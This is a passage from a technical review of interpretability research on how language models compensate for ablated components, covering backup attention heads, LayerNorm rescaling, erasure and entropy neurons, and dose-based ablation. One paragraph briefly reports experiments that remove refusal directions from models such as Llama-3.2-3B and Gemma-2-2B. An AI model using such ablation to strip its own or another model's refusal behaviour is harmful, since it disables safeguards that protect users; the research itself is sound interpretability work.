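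The percentages are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction and their effects simply add, the streams are not redundant. Yet removing both changes the logits twice as much as removing one, which roughly quadruples the KL divergence. Restoring either one then recovers about 75%, close to what Peng and colleagues found for streams 0 and 2. Their ablations may be too large for this approximation to hold, but a high recovery can't count as redundancy without a baseline for additive streams. Conditional co-ablation avoids the problem because it subtracts the logits before squaring, so a purely additive head scores 0.

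The margin in GPT-2 small also avoids this problem, since direct contributions to the margin add up when the normalisation scale is fixed. We can therefore apply the rescue formula to Gong and colleagues' figures. Removing both the name movers and the backups lowers the margin by 1.30. Restoring only the name movers reduces the drop to 0.30, a recovery of 77%, and restoring only the backups reduces it to 0.28, a recovery of 78%. If the two groups were additive, their recoveries would sum to 100%, but they sum to 155%.

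In that calculation, the restored backups can respond to the missing name movers. Peng and colleagues instead restore stored values from the intact model. This makes no difference for two streams at the same layer, because removing one does not change the other at that layer, but it makes a large difference for backup heads. With the name movers removed and the backups frozen at their intact outputs, the margin is about 1.72, compared with 1.27 when both groups are removed and 2.57 in the intact model. The recovery is then about 35% instead of 78%, so a rescue with stored activations would miss more than half of the recovery the backups can provide.

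## Self-repair in Chinchilla and Pythia models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads in GPT-2 small come from dropout. McGrath and colleagues found that a model trained without any dropout also compensates for ablations, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. Their model was a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter relative of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla.

### Ablating whole layers during factual recall

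The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt names a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball". McGrath and colleagues measured the logit of the token the intact model ranked first, after centring the logits by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary.

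They then measured the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP layer. They also measured each layer's total effect under resample ablation, averaged over replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, and the two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers.

To find out what had reduced the damage, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct effect before and after ablating a single layer. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the leading token, while the contributions of the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this increase the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. The increase usually makes up for only part of the ablated layer's contribution.

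The late MLP layers responded differently. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation of an attention layer that had raised this logit, the same MLP layers lowered it less. These layers correspond to the counterweights in the toy network. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a newer model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a character-counting task. It attributes a suppression of about 9% of probability mass to the final layer's attention heads and a further 8% to that layer's MLP. The experiment shows late suppression of correct answers, but it doesn't test whether the suppression weakens after an ablation.

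McGrath and colleagues then ablated every layer on every prompt. They summed the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum with the ablated layer's direct effect. The sum would be zero if the later layers didn't respond and would equal the lost direct effect if they compensated fully. The fitted slope was below one for every layer after the 13th, so compensation was incomplete.

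The 70% restored after ablations in the middle of the model comes both from later attention layers contributing more and from MLPs erasing less. After early ablations, attention accounts for much more of the response, but by layer 22 the MLP response is the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response comes from the MLPs. Compensation is also most regular at layer 23, where the direct effect explains 92% of its variance. The most predictable compensation in this model is therefore mostly due to MLPs erasing less.

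The result from McGrath and colleagues shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout, although dropout might still strengthen backups in GPT-2. They go further and say that the result disproves the dropout explanation. They suggest that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can tolerate the loss, but they describe this as conjecture.

### A measure of self-repair for single heads

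Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text. This is a less drastic intervention than ablating a whole layer, and it covers a wider range of text than factual prompts. Their main model was Pythia-1B, from a suite of open models of different sizes, and they ran it on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset. They tracked the logit of the actual next token, whether or not the model ranked it first.

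They define

self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect),

where Δ means the value after ablation minus the value before. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from unrelated text, whose direct effect on this token is usually close to 0, so Δ(direct effect) is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

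This is the response term from earlier (total effect minus direct effect), except that it also includes any change in the normalisation scale. It is a net figure, so a repair of 0.3 could come from one later head adding 0.3, or from one head adding 0.5 while another, which relied on the ablated head, contributes 0.2 less.

The sign of the measure needs some care, as these invented cases show:

| Direct effect before ablation | Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
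|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a negative contribution |

In overcorrection, later changes add more than the head contributed, so the correct token has a higher logit than in the intact model. In downstream breakage, later components do worse without the head, and the logit falls by more than the head's own contribution. Negative self-repair means breakage only if the head had a positive direct effect. If the head lowered the correct logit, as in the last row, negative self-repair means that later changes brought back part of that reduction.

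### Partial on average, noisy on each token

In Pythia-1B, many heads had a total effect smaller than their direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found the same in other Pythia models, in GPT-2 and in Llama-7B. A typical head has a substantial direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so most of their measurements used only the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial, so ablating a head still changed the logit noticeably.

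Circuit discovery can tolerate partial repair better than full repair, because it only requires deciding whether a component matters. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional reduction in their measured effects won't hide them. Components near the threshold for inclusion are easier to miss, because repair varies between heads and may push one head's measured effect below the threshold but not another's.

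The averages also hide a lot of variation. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. The other two showed no clear relation between direct effect and the change in the logit, even though one of them often had a large direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had seen similarly weak correlations when ablating layers. Since the correlations are also weak for single heads, the size of the intervention isn't enough to explain them.

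Removing a direction could produce an average change of zero because the model never uses that direction, because it fully compensates on every token, or because it overcorrects on half the tokens and undercorrects on the rest. The last case would show up in the distribution of changes across tokens.

Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation and small groups of neurons both contribute to self-repair, but concluded that it is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues challenge that conclusion.

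### How LayerNorm repairs a logit

The heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no attention or MLP block comes after them. Pythia runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding, which is a fixed matrix, follow these heads.

Let r be the final residual stream, let w be the vector that reads the correct token's logit from it, and let S be the number by which LayerNorm divides the stream. Leaving out constant terms,

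logit = r·w ÷ S.

Ablating a last-layer head changes r by some vector ΔH and changes the scaling factor from S to S'. The head's direct effect, measured at the original scale, changes by ΔDE = ΔH·w ÷ S. The new logit is

(r + ΔH)·w ÷ S' = (S/S')(logit + ΔDE).

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula,

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) logit + (S/S') ΔDE.

The first term rescales everything the model had already written, and the second rescales the loss. Subtracting ΔDE as well leaves the repair due to LayerNorm alone:

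self-repair = (S/S' − 1)(logit + ΔDE).

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation reduces the scaling factor so that S/S' = 1.02. The repair is then 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19, and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. With a ratio of about 1.053 the logit doesn't change, and with 1.06 it rises by 0.07. A rescaling of about 5% can therefore cancel the effect of ablating this head, because it multiplies the whole remaining logit.

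The ratio tends to exceed 1 because S is proportional to the length of the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the head contributes a vector of length 1. If this vector points the same way as the rest of the stream, deleting it leaves a length of 9 and S/S' is 1.11. If it is perpendicular, the remaining length is about 9.95 and the ratio is 1.005. Rushing and Nanda suggest that when a head strongly promotes the correct token, other components often promote it too, so their outputs partly align.

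They compared three kinds of ablation on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens for resample ablation, 98.75% for mean ablation and 100% for zero ablation. Resample ablation inserts another vector, which partly makes up for the lost length, while zero ablation inserts nothing. For one last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it. But for one head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

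Repair through LayerNorm doesn't replace what the head computed. When nothing else changes, LayerNorm multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor, so it can make the model more confident but can't change which token ranks first. If an ablation reduces the logit difference between two names to zero, rescaling leaves it at zero, whereas a later head that copies the right name could restore it.

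### How much repair comes from rescaling

To estimate how much self-repair LayerNorm accounts for in general, Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in direct effect of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributed the remaining self-repair to the final LayerNorm scale. On tokens where a head had a large direct effect, LayerNorm repaired around 30% of that effect on average, across many layers and models.

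The 30% figure is less precise than it sounds. Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because dividing by small direct effects gave extreme values. They note that an average of 30% could also arise if LayerNorm's repair exceeded the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5, total repair is 0.3 and LayerNorm supplies 0.15, then LayerNorm accounts for 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the repair. Rushing and Nanda recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists.

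Later measurements suggest that normalisation's share of self-repair depends heavily on the intervention and the task. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated the heads in GPT-2 XL that copy the right name in indirect-object sentences. With ten such heads removed, repair was 0.97 logits, of which only about 0.14 was left for normalisation after subtracting the responses of other components. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits, and its contribution turned slightly negative once more than about 140 heads were removed. Ahmad and colleagues moved the activations of selected neurons towards their values on an opposite statement, and could attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to rescaling. But this intervention doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream as a deletion does, and they still recommend freezing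 the normalisation scale for deletions.

Freezing the scale S at its value in the intact model removes this source of repair from the measurement. When Gong and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small, the backup heads stood out more clearly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same correction to gradient methods. It treats S as a constant because the gradient would otherwise include the rescaling and underestimate the component's importance.

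Another option is to use a model without LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes LayerNorm from GPT-2 models up to GPT-2 XL. These models have no ratio S/S', so any self-repair in them must come from other components. Their other weights may also have changed, so comparisons with the original models would still need care.

### Erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda's second mechanism refines the MLP erasure that McGrath and colleagues found. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that depends on it subtracts 0.7x, so that together they add 0.3x. If removing the early component also silences the neuron, the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the component's direct effect was x, so the repair is 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this repair anti-erasure and the neuron an erasure neuron.

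To find neurons that contribute to self-repair in Pythia-160M, researchers ablated a head just before the final MLP layer. On the tokens where this layer repaired the most, they picked the neuron whose direct effect had risen the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its total effect alone would not have revealed the opposing neuron.

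Selecting the neuron with the largest increase may exaggerate this pattern, because among about 3,000 neurons, that neuron will often be one that started far below zero and had the most room to rise. A single ablation also can't show whether a neuron specifically opposes the removed head's signal or simply responds to an unusual input. The experiment does show that some neurons that oppose the correct token stop doing so after the ablation.

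A few neurons often accounted for a large part of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in a late layer of Llama-7B and examined the final MLP, which has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the most responsive neuron repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They found similarly concentrated repair in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

Roughly 60% of the layer's other neurons barely changed, while the remaining 40% changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Not all the top neurons are erasure neurons. In Llama-7B, only the most responsive one typically had a negative direct effect.

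The responding neurons also differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each selected token, and no neuron appeared in more than 16% of the lists. This is a problem for joint removal because a fixed partner chosen on one set of prompts may contribute little to the compensation on another.

### Repair in small and large Pythia models

Some attention heads behave like erasure neurons. In GPT-2 small, negative name movers lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. Gupta and colleagues looked for similar heads in six Pythia models. They removed heads that promote the right name until the lost direct contribution was about the same in every model. They then measured how much the margin between the right and wrong names fell on 2,000 indirect-object sentences.

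They repeated the measurement with some later heads frozen at the last position. In one condition, they froze the other heads that had responded most strongly, the potential backups. In another, they also froze two suppressing heads.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin, nothing frozen | Backups frozen | Backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
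| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means that the margin rose. In the three smaller models the ablation slightly improved the answer, so an experimenter who looked only at the output might have concluded that the removed heads were useless. The direct contribution shows otherwise, and so does the result of freezing. At 410M, the margin fell by 0.73 once neither group could respond. (At 1.4B, freezing also reduced the contribution removed, to about 0.71.)

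In the larger models, more than half of the loss reached the output, perhaps partly because they have less suppression to release. The suppressing heads lower the intact margin by about 1.1 logits at 410M but only 0.2 at 12B. The largest model still has backups, though. Freezing them increased the damage by 0.30, even though the net change in the remaining heads' direct effects was only 0.07. Later heads can therefore matter a great deal even when the net response is small.

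With both groups frozen, the fall in the three largest models exceeds the contribution removed. The components that remained free must have added to the fall, which is downstream breakage in Rushing and Nanda's sense. The comparison across sizes doesn't establish that larger models repair less on ordinary text, because there is only one trained model of each size and the sentences all follow templates.

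### What direct effects can and can't show

The total effect is the direct effect plus the downstream response, so if a direction has a large direct effect and a small total effect, something downstream must have offset the loss. For a direction v at the final position, removing the projection changes the direct effect by −(h·v)(v·w) ÷ S. If h·v is 6, v·w is 0.5 and S is 3, the change is −1. If the logit then falls by only 0.1, the response is +0.9. We still need other measurements to tell whether the response came from a backup, a counterweight or LayerNorm.

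A direction with no direct effect can still matter through later layers. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, the early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer, yet ablating them did a lot of damage. Only activations at the last token position can reach the next-token logits through the residual stream alone. Activations at earlier positions must pass through an attention head first, so their direct effect is zero however important they are.

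A small direct effect combined with a small total effect isn't conclusive either. For example, a network's output might not depend directly on x, but on a neuron p that copies x and a second neuron q = ReLU(1 − p), with y = p + q. Changing x from 1 to 0 changes p from 1 to 0 and q from 0 to 1, so y stays at 1.

Removing x has no direct effect and no total effect, so the self-repair measure gives 0 − 0 = 0. But p has fallen by 1 and q has risen by 1, so x is a compensated direction. Ablating p would give a self-repair of 1. The measure detects compensation for what a component writes directly to the output, but it misses compensation that happens entirely among later components. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation.

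When the changes in later components add up to zero, detecting them requires recording each component separately. Both studies ablated whole heads or layers, and McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether the Hydra effect occurs for features as well as for direct effects on logits.

### The iterative-inference explanation

Self-repair is puzzling because the ablated components are always present in normal use. Rushing and Nanda consider an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream carries a running prediction of the next token, and many components each add a correction that brings it closer to the right answer. If one component is missing, the error it would have corrected remains in the stream, and a later component that corrects the same kind of error will make a larger correction than usual. This would not require any component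 to detect the ablation or to exist solely as a spare.

Predictions build up gradually over the layers, and models remain fairly accurate without their final layer. These findings are compatible with the hypothesis, but many other designs would also build up an answer in stages.

Rushing and Nanda ran a more specific test of how a head responds to its own output. They added a head's output to the residual stream that the head reads, then ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then had a smaller direct effect, and the reduction grew when they added three or five times the original output. This head therefore does less when its contribution is already present, as the hypothesis predicts. But other heads did more, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

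The backup name movers are also consistent with this account. On more general text, they sometimes copy names even without any ablation. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers read, they began copying names in the indirect-object task too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads normally remove it or mark the task as done.

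Training can change how much self-repair occurs. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked the name mover head 9.9 during fine-tuning on indirect object identification and found that its self-repair grew steadily before a sudden shift. This growth suggests that repair depends partly on what the model has learned, but it would be expected under several explanations, including the conjecture that training favours networks that still work when parts are broken.

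Gupta and colleagues' measurements in the intact Pythia models are harder to explain in a single way. In the four smaller models, the margin for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers, and later layers bring it back down. This looks like successive correction, in which the later layers can lower the margin less if an early contribution disappears. In the 6.9B and 12B models, the average margin is instead highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models form the answer with less need for correction, though they haven't tested this by intervening during training.

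Some evidence also counts against iterative inference as a general description. Rushing and Nanda report, though only from informal observation, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. They also point to circuits in which later heads depend on a specific signal from earlier ones, such as the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task. A later layer can't easily redo such a computation if the components that use the result have already run.

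## Directions the output matrix ignores

For heads in Pythia's last layer, only the final normalisation could offset an ablation. That normalisation can also let a direction affect the model's confidence even when the unembedding barely reads it. Such a direction looks unused because it has almost no direct effect on any logit, and removing it usually leaves the top-ranked token unchanged.

### Large weights with almost no effect on the logits

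*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found this effect while examining neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is presumably useful. In a GPT-2 Medium model, neuron 945 of the last layer had some of the largest weights, yet its effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model.

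Raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a last-layer neuron that moves all logits by nearly the same amount should have almost no effect.

The paper tested this by fixing neuron 945's activation at higher and higher values, and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation greatly increased the number by which the final LayerNorm divides the stream, which shrank the differences between logits. The rank of the correct next token mostly stayed the same, but the entropy of the prediction rose. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability and is 0 when one token has all of it. The paper therefore calls such neurons entropy neurons. A neuron one layer earlier adds a nearly opposite vector to the stream, and raising its activation lowered both the LayerNorm divisor and the entropy.

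The paper acknowledges that forcing an activation to a high value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text. It also mentions cases in which raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

### Finding the null space from singular values

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained why these neurons barely affect the logits. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding W turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits. A singular value decomposition of W gives 768 perpendicular unit directions v₁, v₂, … in the residual stream, each with a singular value σᵢ, which is the length of Wvᵢ. For any vector x,

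|Wx|² = Σ σᵢ²(x·vᵢ)².

Adding a vector of length 1 that lies entirely in the span of the output matrix's singular directions with singular values below 0.01 changes the vector of all 50,257 logits by a length of less than 0.01. These directions form an effective null space rather than an exact one, because their singular values are small but not zero.

When Stolfo and colleagues sorted the singular values of GPT-2 small from largest to smallest, they found a sharp drop to nearly zero around number 755. They took the last 12 directions as the effective null space, and for most of the larger models they took the last 1%. For a neuron that adds multiples of a vector w to the stream, they then computed

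ρ = length of w's projection onto the null space ÷ length of w.

The entropy neurons in GPT-2 small add almost nothing outside the null space. But even at ρ = 0.95, the part of w outside the null space has √(1 − 0.95²), or about 31%, of w's length, and the unembedding maps that part to logits normally.

Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the average row of W from every row before the decomposition. Without this step, a direction that raises all logits equally could have a large singular value even though it can't change the output distribution.

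GPT-2 also has one direction that is null by design. Every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates therefore changes no later computation on any text. This direction is a useful control for ablation experiments, but only in models whose normalisation subtracts the average.

Dropout may enlarge the effective null space of the output matrix. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether dropout was applied to the residual stream during training. The version trained with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was largest for roughly the ten smallest. They suggest that dropout encourages redundant encoding, which leaves some directions with little effect on the output. One pair of models is weak evidence for this, and the researchers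 don't claim that entropy neurons require dropout.

### Ablating neurons with the scale free and frozen

If entropy neurons work through the normalisation, freezing its scale should remove most of their effect. Stolfo and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. They set one last-layer neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the absolute change in the loss, which is the negative log probability of the actual next token. They measured this once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen at its value from before the neuron was changed.

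Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect. The share of an entropy neuron's effect that depended on the scale was about 80% in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. These shares are approximate because they compare averages of absolute changes. If the rescaling and the direct effect push the loss in opposite directions, the two parts don't add up to the total.

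Entropy neurons also affect the loss on ordinary inputs. Stolfo and colleagues capped neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small at its average activation. The loss fell slightly where the model had been right and rose where it had been confidently wrong, so the neuron works as a hedge against confident errors. When a 100-token passage was repeated once, capping the neuron during the repeat cut the output entropy by up to 70%. The cut was up to 20% for six-token phrases that repeat in natural text.

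The neuron's activity during repetition depends on an earlier attention head. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. Earlier layers therefore help control the neuron, even if its output has little effect through the final unembedding.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides an independent check, because removing LayerNorm leaves no scale for the neurons to change. In the experiment, the three strongest entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium were mean-ablated on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In the original model, ablation lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, ablation changed neither measurably, although the same neurons still had large weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. A control model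 that kept LayerNorm but received the same amount of fine-tuning showed a weaker effect than the original, so fine-tuning explains some of the decline but not the complete loss of the effect.

The paper reports that ablation changed GPT-2 XL's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. But its descriptions of the two directions are inconsistent, so it's unclear what happened in that model.

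Freezing the scale also changes the estimated effects of ordinary components. In GPT-2 small, the same paper removed each attention head's output from the final stream and compared the change in the correct token's logit with a frozen-scale estimate. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect.

### Removing a direction just before the final normalisation

The size of the rescaling follows from a short calculation in Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*. They study models with RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides by the stream's root-mean-square size without first subtracting the average. Let h be the residual stream after the last layer, u a unit direction and κ the cosine between them, so that h·u = κ|h|. Removing the projection gives h' = h − (h·u)u. The removed part is perpendicular to what remains, so by Pythagoras

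|h'|² = |h|² − κ²|h|² = (1 − κ²)|h|².

RMSNorm divides by a number proportional to this length. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which we can write as a diagonal matrix G, before the unembedding W produces the logits. With d coordinates in the stream, the new logits are

logits' = (1 − κ²)^(−1/2) × (logits − √d κ WGu).

If WGu = 0, the subtraction disappears and only the factor (1 − κ²)^(−1/2) remains. For κ = 0.6, this factor is 1 ÷ √0.64 = 1.25, so the ablation multiplies every logit by 1.25. In a three-token vocabulary, logits of 4, 2 and 0 would become 5, 2.5 and 0.

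| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | A | A |
| Order of the tokens | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | 2 | 2.5 |
| Probability of A | 0.867 | 0.918 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Loss if A is correct | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Loss if B is correct | 2.14 | 2.59 |

Removing u has the same effect whether the projection was positive or negative, because the factor depends only on κ². Weak alignment has little effect, since κ = 0.1 gives a factor of 1.005. Cosines near 0.6 are large, but they do occur. In Llama-3.2-3B, Dang and Ngo corrected a refusal direction by removing its overlap with the average activation on harmless prompts. The corrected direction had an average cosine of 0.58 with the activations on harmful prompts, and a cosine of that size gives a factor of 1.23. Unlike u in the example, this direction also shifts individual logits,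 so removing it can change the top token.

Deleting a null-space direction always sharpens the prediction, but mean ablation can sharpen or flatten it. Mean ablation replaces the projection p = h·u with an average m, so the squared length of the stream becomes |h|² − p² + m². If |h| = 10, p = 6 and m = 8, the length increases to about 11.3, which multiplies the logits by 0.88 and makes the model less confident.

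The calculation requires several conditions:

- The ablation has to come after the last attention and MLP blocks. Removing u earlier would allow later components to respond, even if the unembedding can't read u at all.
- WGu must be exactly zero. A direction with Wu = 0 doesn't satisfy this automatically, because the gains in G can rotate it out of the null space.
- RMSNorm's small added constant must be negligible. Gemma-2 also passes its logits through a function that limits their size, which preserves their order but not the exact factor.
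- The text stays the same only if the model always outputs its top token. If it samples, multiplying the logits by 1.25 is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8, so the text can change.

The same algebra works for LayerNorm if the coordinates of u sum to zero and one subtracts the mean from h before measuring κ. But LayerNorm may add constants that don't scale with the rest of the logits, and these could change the order of two nearly tied tokens.

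### When the top token does change

The output of entropy neurons in trained models doesn't lie entirely in the unembedding's null space, so ablating them sometimes changes the model's answer. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues looked for these neurons in newer models, including Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, by selecting last-layer neurons with a high ρ and a nearly uniform effect on the logits. In Llama-3-8B these neurons had smaller weights than the others, so large weights don't reliably identify them.

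Tighidet and colleagues gave Phi-1.5 prompts that state a falsehood and then have the model repeat or correct it, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model always output its top token. Setting 12 entropy neurons to their average values hardly changed its answers. Of the prompts it had answered from memory, 0.4% switched to the false answer, compared with 0.2% when they ablated random sets of 12 neurons. Of the prompts it had answered with neither the true answer nor the false one, 2.5% switched to the false one, compared with 0.3% for the random sets.

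The overall switching rate in Phi-1.5 was in the top 1% of 100 random sets. The result was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, where the entropy neurons ranked at about the 91st and 92nd percentiles. Rescaling alone can't reorder the logits, so the switches must come from the part of the neurons' output that the unembedding reads, or from constants that don't scale. In either case, these neurons are only approximately null for the top token.

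*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tested directions from a sparse autoencoder rather than neurons. Some lay close to the effective null space of the unembedding, and removing certain of these shifted the entropy much more than removing random directions did. One had an especially large effect, which shrank when the RMSNorm scale was frozen. But other directions in the same space had a negligible effect on entropy, so a direction in the null space doesn't necessarily control confidence.

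### The metric decides the verdict

In the three-token example, a researcher who records only the top token would conclude that u is null, while one who measures entropy would conclude that the model uses it. In terms of Grant and colleagues' behavioural null space, the two researchers have chosen different functions ψ. Removing u is null when ψ is multiplication by WG or gives the top token, but not when ψ gives the output distribution.

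Average loss can also hide the change. If A is correct 88.4% of the time and B the rest, the small decreases in loss when A is correct cancel the larger increases when B is correct. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging.

A test with few possible answers can miss much larger changes in a model's output. Dang and Ngo removed refusal directions from eight models, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.7 points. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, the standard ablation substantially changed 88% of the answers to harmless open-ended requests. Choosing an MMLU answer requires comparing only four tokens, while an open-ended answer depends on the whole vocabulary at every step.

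A null result can therefore occur even when a direction is neither unused nor compensated. Removing an entropy neuron can change the output in a way the chosen metric misses, without anything offsetting the removal. It is also possible to measure compensation where there is none. In the example, u has no direct effect on A's logit, but removing u raises that logit from 4 to 5. Rushing and Nanda's formula would count this increase as 1 logit of self-repair, although the ablation caused no loss to A's logit that needed repair.

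## Does compensation switch on, or is it always present?

A later component that offsets an ablation may have been inactive in the intact model, like the ReLU neuron in the toy network. Or it may already have been opposing the removed signal, like an erasure neuron, and oppose less once the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works the second way. In their view, a later unit responds to an upstream signal with a fixed strength whether or not anyone intervenes, and ablation only reveals this response.

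Their units are single MLP neurons, single channels of attention heads, and singular directions of weight matrices. Each unit adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by an activation, and the experiments change that activation. This is closer to removing a direction than ablating a head is, but projecting a direction out of the stream deletes everything that earlier components wrote along it, while clamping one neuron deletes only that neuron's contribution.

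### Treating an ablation as a dose

The main task is to judge whether a factual statement is true or false. Every true statement has a false partner that differs only in the asserted fact, such as a different city for the same museum. Take an upstream unit, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, with activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and let m be the midpoint between them. The dose λ then sets the core's activation to

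m + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = +1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint and no longer indicates whether the statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. We can also run the formula backwards. Replacing the core's activation with any value v gives it the dose

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′).

Ordinary ablations are therefore doses too, but the data determine their size. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

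| Replacement | New value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's activation | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean of a dataset with 75% true statements | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Activation from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Activation from another false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation doesn't remove the signal here. On the true statement, it pushes the core past its value for a false one, and on the false statement, it doubles the normal signal. Resample ablation is equally likely to leave the signal alone or reverse it. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the variance of the dose under resampling ranged from 1.35 to 2.48 across cores.

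The dose from mean ablation averages 0 if the dataset is balanced, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0. If the two activations are 5.2 and 4.8 and the mean is 4, the dose on the first statement is −5. Ahmad and colleagues measured mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in magnitude. Such a dose is extreme only relative to the pair's own contrast. It doesn't always mean an unnatural activation, since an activation of 4 may be ordinary for this neuron.

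### Measuring a later unit inside the altered model

To find out how a later unit r responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. Clamp the core at dose λ on a statement and record the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.
2. Clamp the core at the same dose on the partner statement and record r's activation there. Because each dose is relative to the statement's own class, the two core values lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.
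3. Return to the first statement, keep its core clamped, and replace r's activation with the one from step 2.
4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

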